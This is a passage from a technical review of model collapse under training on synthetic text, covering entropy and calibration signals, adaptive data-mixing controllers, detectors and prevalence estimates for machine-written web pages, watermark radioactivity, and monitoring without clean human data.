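Entropy falls when a model learns as well as when it collapses. A model that becomes better at predicting stories should also become more certain about them. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* suggests a way to separate the two cases, which is to compare a model's entropy over its own generations with its log loss on human text. The same comparison is possible on an anchor set. Entropy and loss are equal if the model's probabilities are accurate on average, while entropy well below the loss means the model is more certain than its predictions justify.

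Zhang doesn't compare entropy with log loss, but the published values allow a rough comparison, since log loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity. The entropy comes from anchor prompts and the perplexity from validation text, so small gaps between entropy and log loss mean little.

| Model | Entropy | Log loss | Loss minus entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, generation 0 | 4.52 | 4.22 | −0.30 |
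| Stories, generation 4 | 2.19 | about 3.6 | about 1.4 |
| GPT-2, generation 0 | 3.48 | 3.43 | −0.05 |
| GPT-2, generation 2 | 2.64 | 3.14 | 0.50 |
| GPT-2 with 10% real text | 1.69 | about 3.4 | about 1.7 |

Entropy and loss are nearly equal at the start of both experiments. In GPT-2, the gap between them had reached half a nat by generation 2, when perplexity was at its best and entropy was still far above the alarm threshold. The gap is therefore a promising earlier signal, but the evidence comes from one run and nobody has set a threshold for it in advance.

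The last row shows that the model with 10% real text had become heavily overconfident, even though it predicted human text as well as it had at the start. The alarm was therefore false only if the developer cares about average prediction and not about varied, well-calibrated output. The comparison requires human text to calculate the loss, while entropy can be calculated without it.

### Repairs and the adaptive controller

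Zhang's repair experiments test whether acting early helps. The weakest repair worked better on the models from generations 2 and 4 than on those from generations 6 and 8, while the strongest worked about equally well on all four.

The strongest repair used 80 times as much real text as the weakest (four times the steps at 20 times the share). The damage was reversible at every checkpoint, but late repairs needed more human data. The amount needed didn't rise steadily, since the weakest repair left generation 4 at a lower perplexity than generation 2. It rose around generation 6, about when perplexity itself was deteriorating. An alarm at generation 4 would have been early enough for the weakest repair to work, at least in this run.

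Zhang also built a controller that responds to the measurements automatically. It calculates a trust value from the previous generation's entropy,

τ<sub>g</sub> = max(0.2, min(1, (*H*<sub>g−1</sub>/*H*<sub>0</sub>)²)),

and multiplies the planned share of synthetic text by it. If entropy has fallen to 47% of its starting value, τ is 0.22. A training set that would have been entirely synthetic then contains 22% synthetic text and 78% real text.

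This prevented the explosion in perplexity in all five runs. Zhang presents the controller as working without access to clean real data, but it needs more real text whenever its formula lowers the synthetic share. The synthetic share averaged 27% over the whole experiment, and a loop in which almost three quarters of the training text is real would probably stay healthy even without a controller.

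The comparisons with simpler schedules support this reading. Shuffling the controller's trust values into a random order also prevented collapse, even though the real text no longer arrived when entropy was low. Capping the synthetic share at 50% from generation 4 prevented it too. A constant synthetic share of 27% ended with slightly lower perplexity than the controller. Zhang replies that nobody would know the right constant in advance, and that a controller could adapt if the quality of the data changed. This is reasonable, but the story experiments didn't test it because they kept conditions constant.

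The capped runs are also evidence against using representation drift as an alarm, because a developer watching the drift could not have distinguished them from the runs that failed. Perplexity ended at 13.7 and no capped run collapsed, but drift began to shrink at generation 2.6 on average, almost the same time as in the failed runs. Zhang concludes that hidden contraction continues even when visible collapse doesn't follow.

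In the controlled runs, the trust value reached 0.22 at generation 4, which means that entropy had fallen below the alarm threshold there too. Zhang reports that entropy never went below 2.1 and that perplexity stayed under 12, which can't include the starting model, whose perplexity was 68. A perplexity of 12 is a log loss of 2.5, so entropy and loss were again close, and most of the fall in entropy reflected better prediction.

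In an image experiment, as with the stories, entropy fell before accuracy. A classifier was repeatedly trained on its own labels for 5,000 small photographs, and its accuracy peaked at 37.4% and fell to 25.7% over 25 generations. Before each round, however, the labels were sharpened with a temperature of 0.1, which turns a 60/40 judgement between two classes into 98/2. Sharpening that strong almost guarantees an early fall in entropy. *Learning to Trust Experience* (2026), which introduced the framework behind the controller, leaves open when internal signals are informative enough to rely on.

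### Falling entropy with steady accuracy

Some ways of training on synthetic text can lower a model's entropy while hardly changing its accuracy. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 factual questions, trained it on its own answers and repeated this for five rounds. Entropy on the generated answers fell from 0.293 to 0.117 nats over four rounds, a drop of 60%. Accuracy on 600 exam questions went from 57.3% to 56.7%. An alarm set at half the starting entropy would have gone off, but no meaningful loss of accuracy followed within the experiment.

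Sumit and colleagues then traced the cause. If a model trains once on exact samples from its own distribution *p*, the expected update is zero:

Σ<sub>y</sub> *p*(*y*) ∇ln *p*(*y*) = ∇ Σ<sub>y</sub> *p*(*y*) = ∇1 = 0.

Random error remains, but nothing consistently pushes the model towards greater certainty. The standard loop broke this condition in two ways. It trained on each answer twice, which pulls the model towards that particular answer, and it used top-p sampling at 95%, which always picks the top token when that token's probability is at least 95%. This happened at 73% of steps in the original model and 90% after five rounds, so the sampler excluded all other tokens more often as the model became more certain.

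| Training and sampling | Entropy kept per round |
|---|---|
| Two passes, top-p 95% | 79.5% |
| Two passes, exact sampling | 85.6% |
| One pass, top-p 95% | 94.4% |
| One pass, exact sampling | 100.3% |

Repeated training caused most of the fall and truncation caused the rest. The last row comes from a single run. Both causes were also present in the earlier experiments. Gambetta and colleagues trained for five passes on text sampled at a temperature of 0.6, and Zhang used several passes and a temperature of 0.7. These settings probably caused some of the entropy loss in those studies, and changing them would reduce it.

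The model's accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0% on the fifth of questions where it was most confident, a decline that overall accuracy did not show. Users who rely on a model's confidence would notice this. Sumit and colleagues had set out to test whether calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, degrades before accuracy does. One of three runs supported the idea and the other two were inconclusive, but overall accuracy did not degrade in any of them.

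High entropy can also be a warning sign. When the team replaced half of each round's answers with the datasets' reference answers, entropy roughly tripled in four rounds. In a model that started out calibrated, average confidence ended 19 percentage points below accuracy. An entropy alarm therefore needs both an upper and a lower limit.

### Entropy in reinforcement learning

Developers also train models on their own outputs through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training makes the successful attempts more likely. An outside check on the answers adds information that training on unchecked outputs lacks. Entropy usually falls during reinforcement learning too, but performance rises at the same time.

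Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, tracked this in 11 models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, trained on mathematics and coding. They found that accuracy *R* closely followed

*R* = −*a* e<sup>*H*</sup> + *b*,

where *H* is the average next-token entropy and *a* and *b* depend on the model and the training data. Accuracy therefore has a predictable ceiling of *b* − *a*, which the model reaches when no entropy remains. Lowering entropy from 1 to 0 adds 1.72*a* to accuracy, while lowering it from 0.1 to 0 adds only 0.11*a*. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps.

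Cui and colleagues used the relation to forecast accuracy for models from the Qwen2.5 family. They fitted *a* and *b* to the first 36 steps and predicted accuracy over the next 200, with a typical error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in coding. They also explain why entropy falls. The change in entropy at each step is approximately minus the covariance between a token's log-probability and the change in its score, so entropy drops when training mostly rewards tokens that already have a high probability.

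The relation between entropy and accuracy may not be universal. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) found clear exceptions in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, where they trained a seven-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone. During training, the correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.89 on a coding test, +0.63 on a test of following instructions and close to zero on several mathematics tests. When they added a term that held entropy near its starting level, accuracy on a mathematics competition still improved and ended higher than without the term.

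Low entropy was associated with less varied answers and with overconfidence. Jin and colleagues found that, after training, the model gave higher probability to both its right and wrong answers, and the gap between them had narrowed. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account with much more limited evidence, describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps as it stopped trying new approaches.

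If a developer alternates reinforcement learning with training on synthetic text, entropy could fall sharply between a model measured before reinforcement learning and a successor measured after it, for reasons that have little to do with the feedback loop. Developers can avoid this problem by measuring every generation at the same stage of training. Measuring before and after each stage also shows which stage lowered the entropy.

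## Screening training data for machine-written text

A developer can measure a model's outputs and entropy only after training it, but can check the training data beforehand. Checking the data can cost far less than a training run. If a large share is machine-written, the developer can still remove some of it, add human text or use an older collection.

Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) note in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* that synthetic data are now a standard component of language-model training. Developers who generate such text can keep a list of the generated documents, so they need screening only for text of unknown origin, mostly web pages.

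### Judging documents and estimating shares

A document detector labels one text at a time. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) describe two error rates. The false-positive rate is the share of human texts the detector labels as machine-written, and the false-negative rate is the share of machine-written texts it labels as human. Sensitivity is one minus the false-negative rate.

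When machine-written text is uncommon, even a detector with a low false-positive rate can flag many human-written documents for each machine-written one it catches. Suppose 200 of 10,000 documents are machine-written, and a detector has a sensitivity of 72% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags 144 of the machine-written documents and 98 of the human-written ones, so about 40% of the flagged documents are human-written.

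Combining detectors can reduce false positives. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) reports a test of GPTZero and Binoculars, which work in different ways, with each set to flag at most 1% of articles from before March 2022. Of 2,909 English articles created in August 2024, GPTZero flagged 156 and Binoculars flagged 96, with 45 flagged by both. Among the older articles, GPTZero flagged 39 and Binoculars 31, with none flagged by both. An article that both detectors flag is therefore very likely to be machine-written. But requiring agreement would miss the 162 new articles that only one detector flagged, many of which are probably machine-written too.

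Estimating the overall share of machine-written text in a crawl is easier than identifying the individual pages, because errors on individual documents can cancel out or be subtracted. The estimate is enough to check whether a new crawl is more contaminated than the last, but a developer who wants to delete machine-written pages has to classify each page.

### Estimating the share from word frequencies

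Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, estimate the share without judging any document. They assume that the text is a mixture. If *P* is the distribution of human sentences, *Q* is the distribution of machine-written ones and α is the machine-written share, then the observed sentences come from

(1 − α)*P* + α*Q*.

With a single word, the calculation takes one line. Let *p* be the fraction of human sentences that contain the word, *q* the fraction of machine-written sentences that contain it, and *r* the fraction in the text under examination. Then *r* = (1 − α)*p* + α*q*, so

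α = (*r* − *p*)/(*q* − *p*).

Suppose "intricate" appears in 0.1% of human sentences and 2.1% of machine-written ones. If it appears in 300 of 100,000 new sentences, or 0.3%, the estimated share of machine-written sentences is (0.3 − 0.1)/(2.1 − 0.1) = 10%. The standard error from sampling is about 0.9 percentage points.

One word is a fragile basis for an estimate, so Liang and colleagues use every adjective except technical keywords. They found adjectives more stable than other parts of speech. For each adjective *t*, they count the fraction of human sentences that contain it, *p*(*t*), and the fraction of machine-written sentences that do, *q*(*t*). They treat the adjectives in a sentence as independent, which gives the probability of a human sentence *x* as

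*P*(*x*) = Π<sub>t in x</sub> *p*(*t*) × Π<sub>t not in x</sub> (1 − *p*(*t*)).

*Q*(*x*) has the same form. The estimate is the value of α that maximises

Σ<sub>i</sub> ln((1 − α)*P*(*x*<sub>i</sub>) + α*Q*(*x*<sub>i</sub>)).

This maximum is at the value given by the simple formula when only one word is used. With many words, a sentence with several adjectives typical of machine-written text counts as stronger evidence than a sentence with only one.

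### What the two reference samples must contain

The human sample has to match the new text in genre, subject and period. If people started to use "intricate" in 0.15% of sentences instead of 0.1%, the one-word formula would give a machine-written share of 2.5% for text that has none. The sample must also be free of machine-written text. If a fraction *c* of it is machine-written, the formula gives (α − *c*)/(1 − *c*) instead of α, so a true share of 10% comes out as 6.25% when *c* is 4%. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) applies the method with human frequencies from computer science abstracts published before November 2023. That cutoff is almost a year after the release of ChatGPT, so the paper's estimates may be slightly low. Without a trustworthy human sample, the share may not be identifiable.

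The machine-written sample should come from the models people use, working on the same tasks. Liang and colleagues studied peer reviews of scientific papers, so they gave a language model the papers and the reviewers' instructions. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes having a model rewrite human paragraphs while keeping almost the same content, so that a difference in subject isn't mistaken for a difference in authorship. An outdated sample can also skew the estimate. If newer models use "intricate" in only 1.1% of sentences, the 10% estimate in the example should have been 20%.

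Liang and colleagues built their samples from reviews for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, written between 2018 and 2022. They tested the method on mixtures with known shares of machine-written text between 0% and 25%. Its estimates of the share were off by less than 1.8 percentage points for ICLR reviews from 2023 and less than 2.4 points for a robotics conference. The best document classifier in their comparison had errors of 6.2 points on the same kind of text and 11.2 points on other conferences.

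On real reviews, the estimate for ICLR rose from 1.6% before ChatGPT to 10.6% in 2024. It reached 16.9% at EMNLP, a language-processing conference, but did not rise significantly at the Nature family of journals. The 1.6% is probably the method's error, because almost none of those earlier reviews could have been machine-written. Correcting typos and grammar with ChatGPT hardly changed the estimate, but using a model to expand a reviewer's notes into full paragraphs raised it. The estimates therefore include text whose ideas came from a person.

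### How much of the web is machine-written

The web contains too many genres for one pair of word lists, so the main prevalence studies use document detectors. The one-word formula still applies if a detector's flag replaces the word, with *p* as the false-positive rate, *q* as the sensitivity and *r* as the fraction of pages flagged.

In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) drew 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots by Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that supplies much of the text used to train language models. They scored the pages with Open Pangram, a free detector trained on labelled examples. In July 2026, 10% of pages showed significant signs of machine writing or editing. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, the figure was 35%.

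Pew Research Center explains in its methodology that only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and that these aren't a random subset. Open Pangram flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, which are presumably false positives. On 62,370 pages, it agreed with its developer's more accurate commercial model 96% of the time. This figure overstates how well they match, because two detectors that rarely flag anything will agree on most pages. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.61, where 1 is perfect.

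Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that a much higher share of pages, 24%, contained machine-written or machine-edited text in August 2026. They analysed 5.1 million Common Crawl pages in all languages from 2019 to August 2026, and corrected for both kinds of detector error. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points per year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points per year in the two years before.

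| Study | Pages counted | Date | Machine-written share | Corrected for detector errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, any age | July 2026 | 10% | No |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% | No |
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages, any age | August 2026 | 24% | Yes |
| Visokay and colleagues | English only, any age | August 2026 | 32.8% | Yes |
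| Dolezal and colleagues | English, newly published | Mid-2025 | 35% | No |

The last row comes from Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*. They sampled pages from the Internet Archive and scored the longest paragraph from each with a commercial Pangram model. They also found that pages flagged as machine-written were 33% more similar to one another in embedding space than other pages were.

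### Why the estimates differ

Pew puts the machine-written share of English pages at 10%, while Visokay and colleagues put it at 32.8%, a surprising gap given that both studies ran Open Pangram on Common Crawl. Correcting for detector errors explains little of it. With a false-positive rate of 1% and the sensitivity of about 72.5% that Visokay and colleagues measured, Pew's 10% rises only to 12.6%. Visokay and colleagues' own error rates imply that the detector flagged roughly 27% of their English pages before correction.

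The difference probably lies in how the two teams used the detector. Visokay and colleagues set their threshold to flag 1% of human text in a standard test collection, but the detector then flagged 4.5% of English-only web pages from before 2022. Pew's threshold flagged about 1%, so it was stricter in practice and presumably missed more machine-written pages. Visokay and colleagues also extracted the main text of each page and dropped pages with fewer than 500 characters. Pew scored the full body text, where menus and notices may dilute the signs of machine writing.

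The higher estimate depends heavily on the detector's sensitivity, which nobody can measure directly on web pages of unknown origin. In labelled test collections, Open Pangram's sensitivity to English machine-written text ranged from 66% to 100%. Applying those two values to the 27% gives English shares of 36% and 23% respectively, a far wider range than the published interval of 32.2% to 33.4%. A second detector, intended as an independent check on English pages, was barely better than chance on them.

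The 17.0% figure for pages with no English is even less certain, because it relies on a detector sensitivity of 36.3%, measured on text from models of about 2023. If the detector catches twice that share of today's non-English machine text, the true share of such pages is about half as large.

The machine-written share of web pages is probably substantial and growing, and higher among new pages. For monitoring, the exact level matters less than applying the same detector in the same way to every crawl. These percentages don't measure the machine-written share of a training set, because developers discard most of what they collect and their quality filters may favour or penalise machine-written pages.

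### What a filter removes

Deleting every page that a detector flags would reduce contamination but not eliminate it. If 32.8% of English-only pages are machine-written, and the detector has a sensitivity of 72.5% and a false-positive rate of 4.5%, 12% of the pages left after filtering would still be machine-written. Filtering would also delete 4.5% of the human-written pages.

Open Pangram does much worse on bilingual pages, flagging 28.5% of those from before 2022. If its sensitivity is the same as for English, about 61% of the bilingual pages it flags today are human-written. The false positives also cluster on particular websites, apparently because the detector reacts to page templates. Filtering with such a detector could remove uncommon languages and whole sites from a training set, causing the loss of rare content that the filter was meant to prevent.

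A better detector would reduce the damage. Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram 4, a commercial model, on 20,100 pages from before 2022, and it flagged only two. But Pangram charges by the word, so screening billions of pages would be expensive. Another option, which *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (2026) attributes to Drayson and colleagues, is to use detector scores to resample the data towards human-like text. This avoids an all-or-nothing decision about each page, but it still favours whatever text the detector scores as typical of people.

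Choosing sources by type has a similar drawback. Visokay and colleagues found machine-written text on 27.5% of pages from the websites with the fewest important links, compared with 11.6% on the most central ones. The share was 29.5% on .com addresses and about 6% on .edu and .gov. Dropping the obscure sites would remove much of the machine-written text, but it would also remove the small-business, local-organisation and personal pages where unusual content is most likely to appear.

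### Telltale phrases and trial models in FineWeb

Dataset builders have also used much simpler tools to look for contamination. Hugging Face's *FineWeb* is a public collection of 15 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, released in 2024. Its builders counted seven expressions that ChatGPT used often, including "delve", "rich tapestry" and "as a large language model". The frequency of these expressions stayed roughly constant until the crawl of early 2023, then rose steeply.

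The count takes little computation and is easy to repeat, but it doesn't measure the share of pages that are machine-written. Estimating that share would require knowing how often current machine-written pages contain the expressions, which changes as models change. Bestvater and colleagues tracked a longer list of 27 words and phrases on pages published after ChatGPT's release. The list's frequency fell from 28.2 to 26.0 per 10,000 words between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Over the same period, the share of .com pages that their detector flagged rose from 6.6% to 9.4%. A developer who relied on the word list alone would have concluded that contamination had started to decline.

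Hugging Face also tested each crawl directly by training two models of 1.8 billion parameters, each on a separate random sample of 27 billion tokens, and averaging their benchmark scores. This took 192 models and more than 60,000 hours of processor time. Some crawls produced much better models than others, for reasons the team could not identify. Models trained on the most recent crawls scored well despite the rise in telltale phrases.

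The builders conclude that synthetic data did not seem to do drastic harm at this scale, but say that larger training runs might turn out differently. The experiment is also limited as a test for early collapse, because average benchmark scores are a poor measure of rare content and each model was trained once on a crawl, not in a feedback loop. Still, it is one of the few checks at a realistic scale, and it shows that a high share of machine-written text does not by itself establish harm.

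### SynthSentry: one score from three statistics

The methods so far look for signs of machine authorship. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, look instead for changes associated with model collapse, using three statistics:

1. Lexical diversity, based on the type–token ratio, should fall.
2. The curve of phrase frequencies should become steeper and end sooner as rare phrases disappear.
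3. Different language models should agree more closely about how predictable the text is. The team scores the first 256 tokens of each document with three small models of 70 to 125 million parameters, and takes the variance of their average losses.

Each statistic is calculated for every document, the most extreme values at both ends are discarded, and the rest are averaged. Discarding the extremes protects the average against malformed documents, but it can also hide contamination that affects only a few documents.

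The score measures how far the corpus lies from a clean sample. If *f* is the vector of three statistics, and μ and Σ are their mean and covariance in clean text, the score is the Mahalanobis distance

*s* = √((*f* − μ)<sup>T</sup> Σ<sup>−1</sup> (*f* − μ)).

The covariance matters when statistics usually move together. Suppose two statistics have a correlation of 0.8 in clean text. A corpus two standard deviations above average on both has a distance of 2.1, because high values of one normally accompany high values of the other. A corpus two standard deviations above average on one and two below on the other has a distance of 6.3. The score doesn't record direction, so text with an unusually rich vocabulary can also set off the alarm. Myakala and colleagues therefore report how much each component contributed.

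### How SynthSentry sets its threshold

A threshold with a 5% false-positive target should flag only 5% of clean samples. Myakala and colleagues first set their threshold using the scores of the same 15 documents they had used to calculate μ and Σ. Those documents lie closer to their own average than new documents do, and 15 scores are too few to estimate the top 5% well. The false-positive rate was 21.1% for encyclopedic, legal and clinical text, and changing the target to 1% barely lowered it.

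They then set the threshold using repeated random samples from a separate pool of 100 clean documents. This brought the rates for all six types of text to between 4.4% and 6.7%. At the 1% target, the rates ranged from 0% to 2.2%.

| Type of text | False positives, naive threshold | False positives, separate pool |
|---|---|---|
| General web | 10.0% | 4.4% |
| News | 0.0% | 5.6% |
| Encyclopedic | 21.1% | 4.4% |
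| Legal | 21.1% | 4.4% |
| Clinical | 21.1% | 4.4% |
| Source code | 7.8% | 6.7% |

The improvement is large enough to take seriously, but the exact rates are uncertain. Each comes from 90 tests, so 4.4% means four false alarms, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 11%. Apart from the source code, the "human" documents came from templates written for the experiment, which are less varied than real legal or clinical writing. The calibration test also replaced the three language models with a substitute that needs less computation.

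### How well the score ranks contamination

To test whether higher scores meant more contamination, Myakala and colleagues built 36 collections of 20 documents each, mixing clean sentences with repetitive templates in six proportions. They measured the rank correlation between each score and the true proportion of templates, where 1 means a perfect ranking. The combined score reached 0.930, lower than both lexical diversity alone (0.969) and a simple average of the three statistics (0.952).

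Repetitive templates are easy for a vocabulary measure to detect, so this doesn't show that the other two statistics are useless. They might do better on fluent text that keeps a broad vocabulary but lacks rare phrases, though there is no evidence of this yet. On one processor core, running the three language models took at least 3,674 hours per billion tokens, compared with at most 2.6 hours for lexical diversity and the other statistic that doesn't use them. Running the models only on borderline parts of the collection saved about 62% of that time. Graphics processors would reduce it further, but the team had none to test.

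A separate experiment used text generated by real language models. When a generated document was paired with a clean one, the generated one scored higher 81% to 97% of the time, depending on the generator. But each comparison used only 12 documents of each kind.

The team also tried removing the highest-scoring parts of a contaminated training set. They mixed eight invented facts into a small collection that was 70% synthetic, trained a small model on it and tested its recall of the facts. Recall was already perfect or nearly perfect without any removal, so removal had little room to improve it. When they removed 75% of the collection, they began to delete the facts themselves, and recall fell by a quarter of the total.

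Myakala and colleagues never tested text from a feedback loop, which is the largest gap in their work. They planned to generate text over five generations, but every experiment used templates or a single round of generation. Their score may therefore respond to machine-written text in general without rising as collapse progresses. They also did not compare the score with existing document detectors. For now, their best-supported advice is about calibration, and that advice applies to almost any screening score.

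### Tracing a model's outputs with watermarks

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a model's provider adds to text as the model generates it. Detecting the pattern removes the need to guess from style whether a machine wrote the text. According to *TextSeal* (2026), Google Translate presumably used a watermark from 2011 to keep its own translations out of its future training data. *BitMark* (2025) proposes the same use for images.

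One common method works as follows:

1. Before each new token, the program combines the last few tokens with a secret key to produce a random seed.
2. The seed selects part of the vocabulary, such as a quarter, as a "green list".
3. The program raises the probability of the green tokens and then samples as usual.
4. Anyone with the key can recreate the green lists and count how many tokens in a text belong to them.

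If a watermark's green lists contain a quarter of the vocabulary, about 50 of the tokens in a 200-token unmarked text should be green. The chance of finding 80 or more is about two in a million. If the text is long enough, a watermark can have a far lower false-positive rate than a detector that relies on style.

A watermark's pattern can also pass into a model trained on the watermarked text, which Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) call radioactivity in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*. They had a seven-billion-parameter model write 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, then fine-tuned another model of about the same size on mixtures in which between 0% and 100% of the pairs were watermarked.

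The watermark is hard to detect in the second model's ordinary output because only a faint trace remains. Sander and colleagues fed watermarked text through the second model and checked whether its predictions for the next token fell on the green lists more often than chance would allow. When 5% of the fine-tuning data carried the watermark, the probability of getting such a strong result from a model not trained on watermarked text was below 1 in 100,000. The tester did not need to know which texts the model had trained on. Average accuracy on four standard tests stayed between 15.5% and 15.9% whatever the watermarked share, so ordinary evaluation would not have revealed the source of the data.

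This version of the test requires access to the model's predictions. A tester who has only the model's generated text can still look for the pattern, but the signal is weaker. A positive result shows that the model trained on watermarked text, but not how much of the training data was machine-written.

A careless test can also flag a model that never trained on the watermarked text. If a green sequence appears earlier in a passage, the model may copy it, so the test has to skip sequences already in the context and count each remaining one only once. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) points out that false positives also arise when the watermarking method selects among longer passages, because the test assumes that the watermark acts on each token separately. Such a method favours passages whose most natural words happen to be green, so any similar model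 will predict green tokens too often, even if it has never trained on the text.

### When most generators carry no watermark

The absence of a watermark is weak evidence that a person wrote the text. Suppose 30% of a collection is machine-written, but only a fifth of that text carries a detectable watermark. A perfect watermark filter would remove 6% of the collection, and 26% of what remained would still be machine-written. The 6% would be a lower limit on contamination, and the developer could not estimate the total from it without knowing what fraction of machine-written text has a detectable watermark.

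Wider adoption requires the companies that run the models to add the watermark and share the key or a detection tool. One reason for them to hesitate is that watermarking can change how safe and helpful a model's responses are, beyond any effect on fluency, as *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) reports. Another is that text watermarks are easy to circumvent, according to Dolezal and colleagues.

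Without a watermark, it is much harder to detect whether a later model was trained on another model's outputs. Sander and colleagues explain that the alternative, membership inference, tests whether a model assigns unusually high probabilities to particular texts. The tester needs both the texts and access to those probabilities. A company would have to store everything its model had written, and a dataset builder who finds an anonymous web page has no such record.

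Dolezal and colleagues suggest certifying human work with cryptographic signatures instead of trying to mark all machine output. A signature can show who published a text and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether the publisher used a model to write it, so a signed collection would still depend on trusting the signers.

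## What can be detected without clean human data

Most of the measurements so far compare a model or a corpus with text of known human origin. A developer with little or no such text can still detect some kinds of degradation. How much they can detect depends on whether they have a large trusted archive, a small trusted sample, outputs saved from the first model in the loop, or nothing older than the previous generation.

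### A large trusted archive

The usual archive is text collected before 2022, because language models had written very little of the web by then. Visokay and colleagues used 30 Common Crawl snapshots from 2019 to 2021 as a human-written control. The snapshots in their study average 1.59 billion pages with usable text, so a name that occurs on one page in 100 million would appear on about 16 pages in an average snapshot.

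An archive can supply long lists of rare words, names and facts, and an evaluator can check which of them a model still produces or recalls. The main limit is then how many outputs the evaluator can generate. Because the archive stays fixed, small losses over successive model generations also add up to a visible one.

An archive that ends in 2021 cannot be used to check whether a model has lost rare knowledge about 2024. It also cannot show, on its own, whether a difference comes from machine-written text or from ordinary changes in language.

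### A small trusted sample

A thousand human documents are enough to measure a model's average loss on human text, compare that loss with the model's entropy, and roughly estimate a detector's false-positive rate. They are a poor guide to rare content, because comparing a model's output with the sample can't show that the model has lost an item the sample lacks. An item that appears in 1 in 1,000 documents has a 37% chance of being absent from the sample, and an item that appears in 1 in 10,000 has a 90% chance.

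Good–Turing estimation estimates how much the human sample misses, but doesn't identify what is missing. For the 100 human sentences about pets, it gave an estimate of 5%, meaning that about one in 20 such sentences would mention an animal absent from the sample. A model could stop mentioning all of those animals without changing any measure based on the sample.

A small set of trusted data is more useful if the evaluator chooses the items deliberately. For example, a thousand verified rare facts test the tail of the distribution more directly than a thousand random documents, which contain mostly common content.

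### Only the first model's outputs

A developer who has saved the first model can use it to generate as many reference outputs as they want. Comparing later models with these outputs shows what the loop has lost since then, but not what the first model failed to learn. In the pet example, generation 1 had already lost the tortoise and the axolotl. A developer who used it as the baseline would find that one of five animals had disappeared by generation 3, when the true loss was three of seven.

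The gap is probably worst for rare content, because LeBrun and colleagues found that models assign too little probability to rare sentences after just one round of training. Distance from the first model also doesn't distinguish degradation from other changes. If later models train on some new human text and learn new subjects, their outputs also move away from the first model's.

### Only the previous generation

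Suppose that the spread of a model's outputs falls by 2% per generation, and that a developer compares each model only with its predecessor and accepts changes of up to 5%. Every comparison passes. After *k* generations the remaining spread is 0.98<sup>*k*</sup>, which reaches one half when

*k* = ln 0.5 / ln 0.98 = 34.3.

Spread therefore halves in about 34 generations without a single failed check.

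Tightening the tolerance helps only if the measurements are precise. If each measurement has a standard error of 2%, the difference between two has a standard error of 2.8%. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would then detect a true 2% fall less than a fifth of the time.

Keeping old results solves most of the problem, because multiplying the successive ratios gives the total change since the start. If the developer measures both models afresh for every comparison, the errors accumulate too, but more slowly than the decline. With the same standard error for each comparison, a test of the total change would have an 80% chance of detecting the decline after about 13 generations, when spread has fallen by 23%. If the developer has saved the first generation's outputs and compares the latest model with them, the test needs only four generations, by which time spread has fallen by 8%.

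Comparing a model only with the previous generation can miss a large earlier decline. In Zhang's published values for the GPT-2 run in *Silent Collapse*, entropy fell by 41% between generations 3 and 4 but by only 2.5% between generations 9 and 10. By then it was at 22% of its starting value. A developer who began monitoring at generation 9 would have seen an almost stable model. Comparison with the previous generation is still useful because it catches sudden faults, such as the shared random seeds that Liu and Han traced.

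The previous model can also help identify where new data came from. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026) analyses a loop in which a model learns to label examples as yes or no. All the labels in the first dataset are correct. In each later round, the previous model supplies a share α of the labels and the rest are correct, but the learner can't tell which are which.

In this setting, an error on a rare example can become permanent. An example that occurs about once per dataset has roughly a 37% chance of not appearing in the first dataset, in which case the model has to guess its label. If the guess is wrong, every machine label for that example in the next round repeats the error. Standard training follows the majority of labels, so when α, the share of machine-made labels, is above one half, the wrong labels may stay in the majority forever. By the standard formula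 for a biased random walk, the chance of this is 2α − 1, or 20% when 60% of the labels are machine-made. Checking the data against the previous model would show mostly agreement.

Amin and colleagues get round this by using the labels that differ from the previous model's answers. Such a label can't have come from that model, so it must be correct. Their method learns from these examples where the previous model was wrong, and its error shrinks towards zero as long as the share of synthetic labels, α, is below 100%. However, it assumes that one known model produced all the synthetic labels, that the other labels are always correct and that the developer knows α exactly. They suggest that a developer could estimate α by releasing a model that always answers no, then one that always answers yes, and measuring how much the share of yes labels rises in the collected data. No company would do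 this with a real product, and the web contains text from many models.

### Why the machine-written share has no unique answer

Learning α from the text alone is harder than it looks. Write *p*(*w*) for the frequency of a word *w* in the corpus, *h*(*w*) for its frequency in human text and *g*(*w*) for its frequency in machine-written text. Then

*p*(*w*) = (1 − α)*h*(*w*) + α*g*(*w*).

The word-frequency method of Liang and colleagues works because they estimate both *h* and *g* from samples of known authorship. Without clean human text, the developer may know *p* and *g* but not *h*.

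1. Solving for the human frequency gives *h*(*w*) = (*p*(*w*) − α*g*(*w*))/(1 − α).
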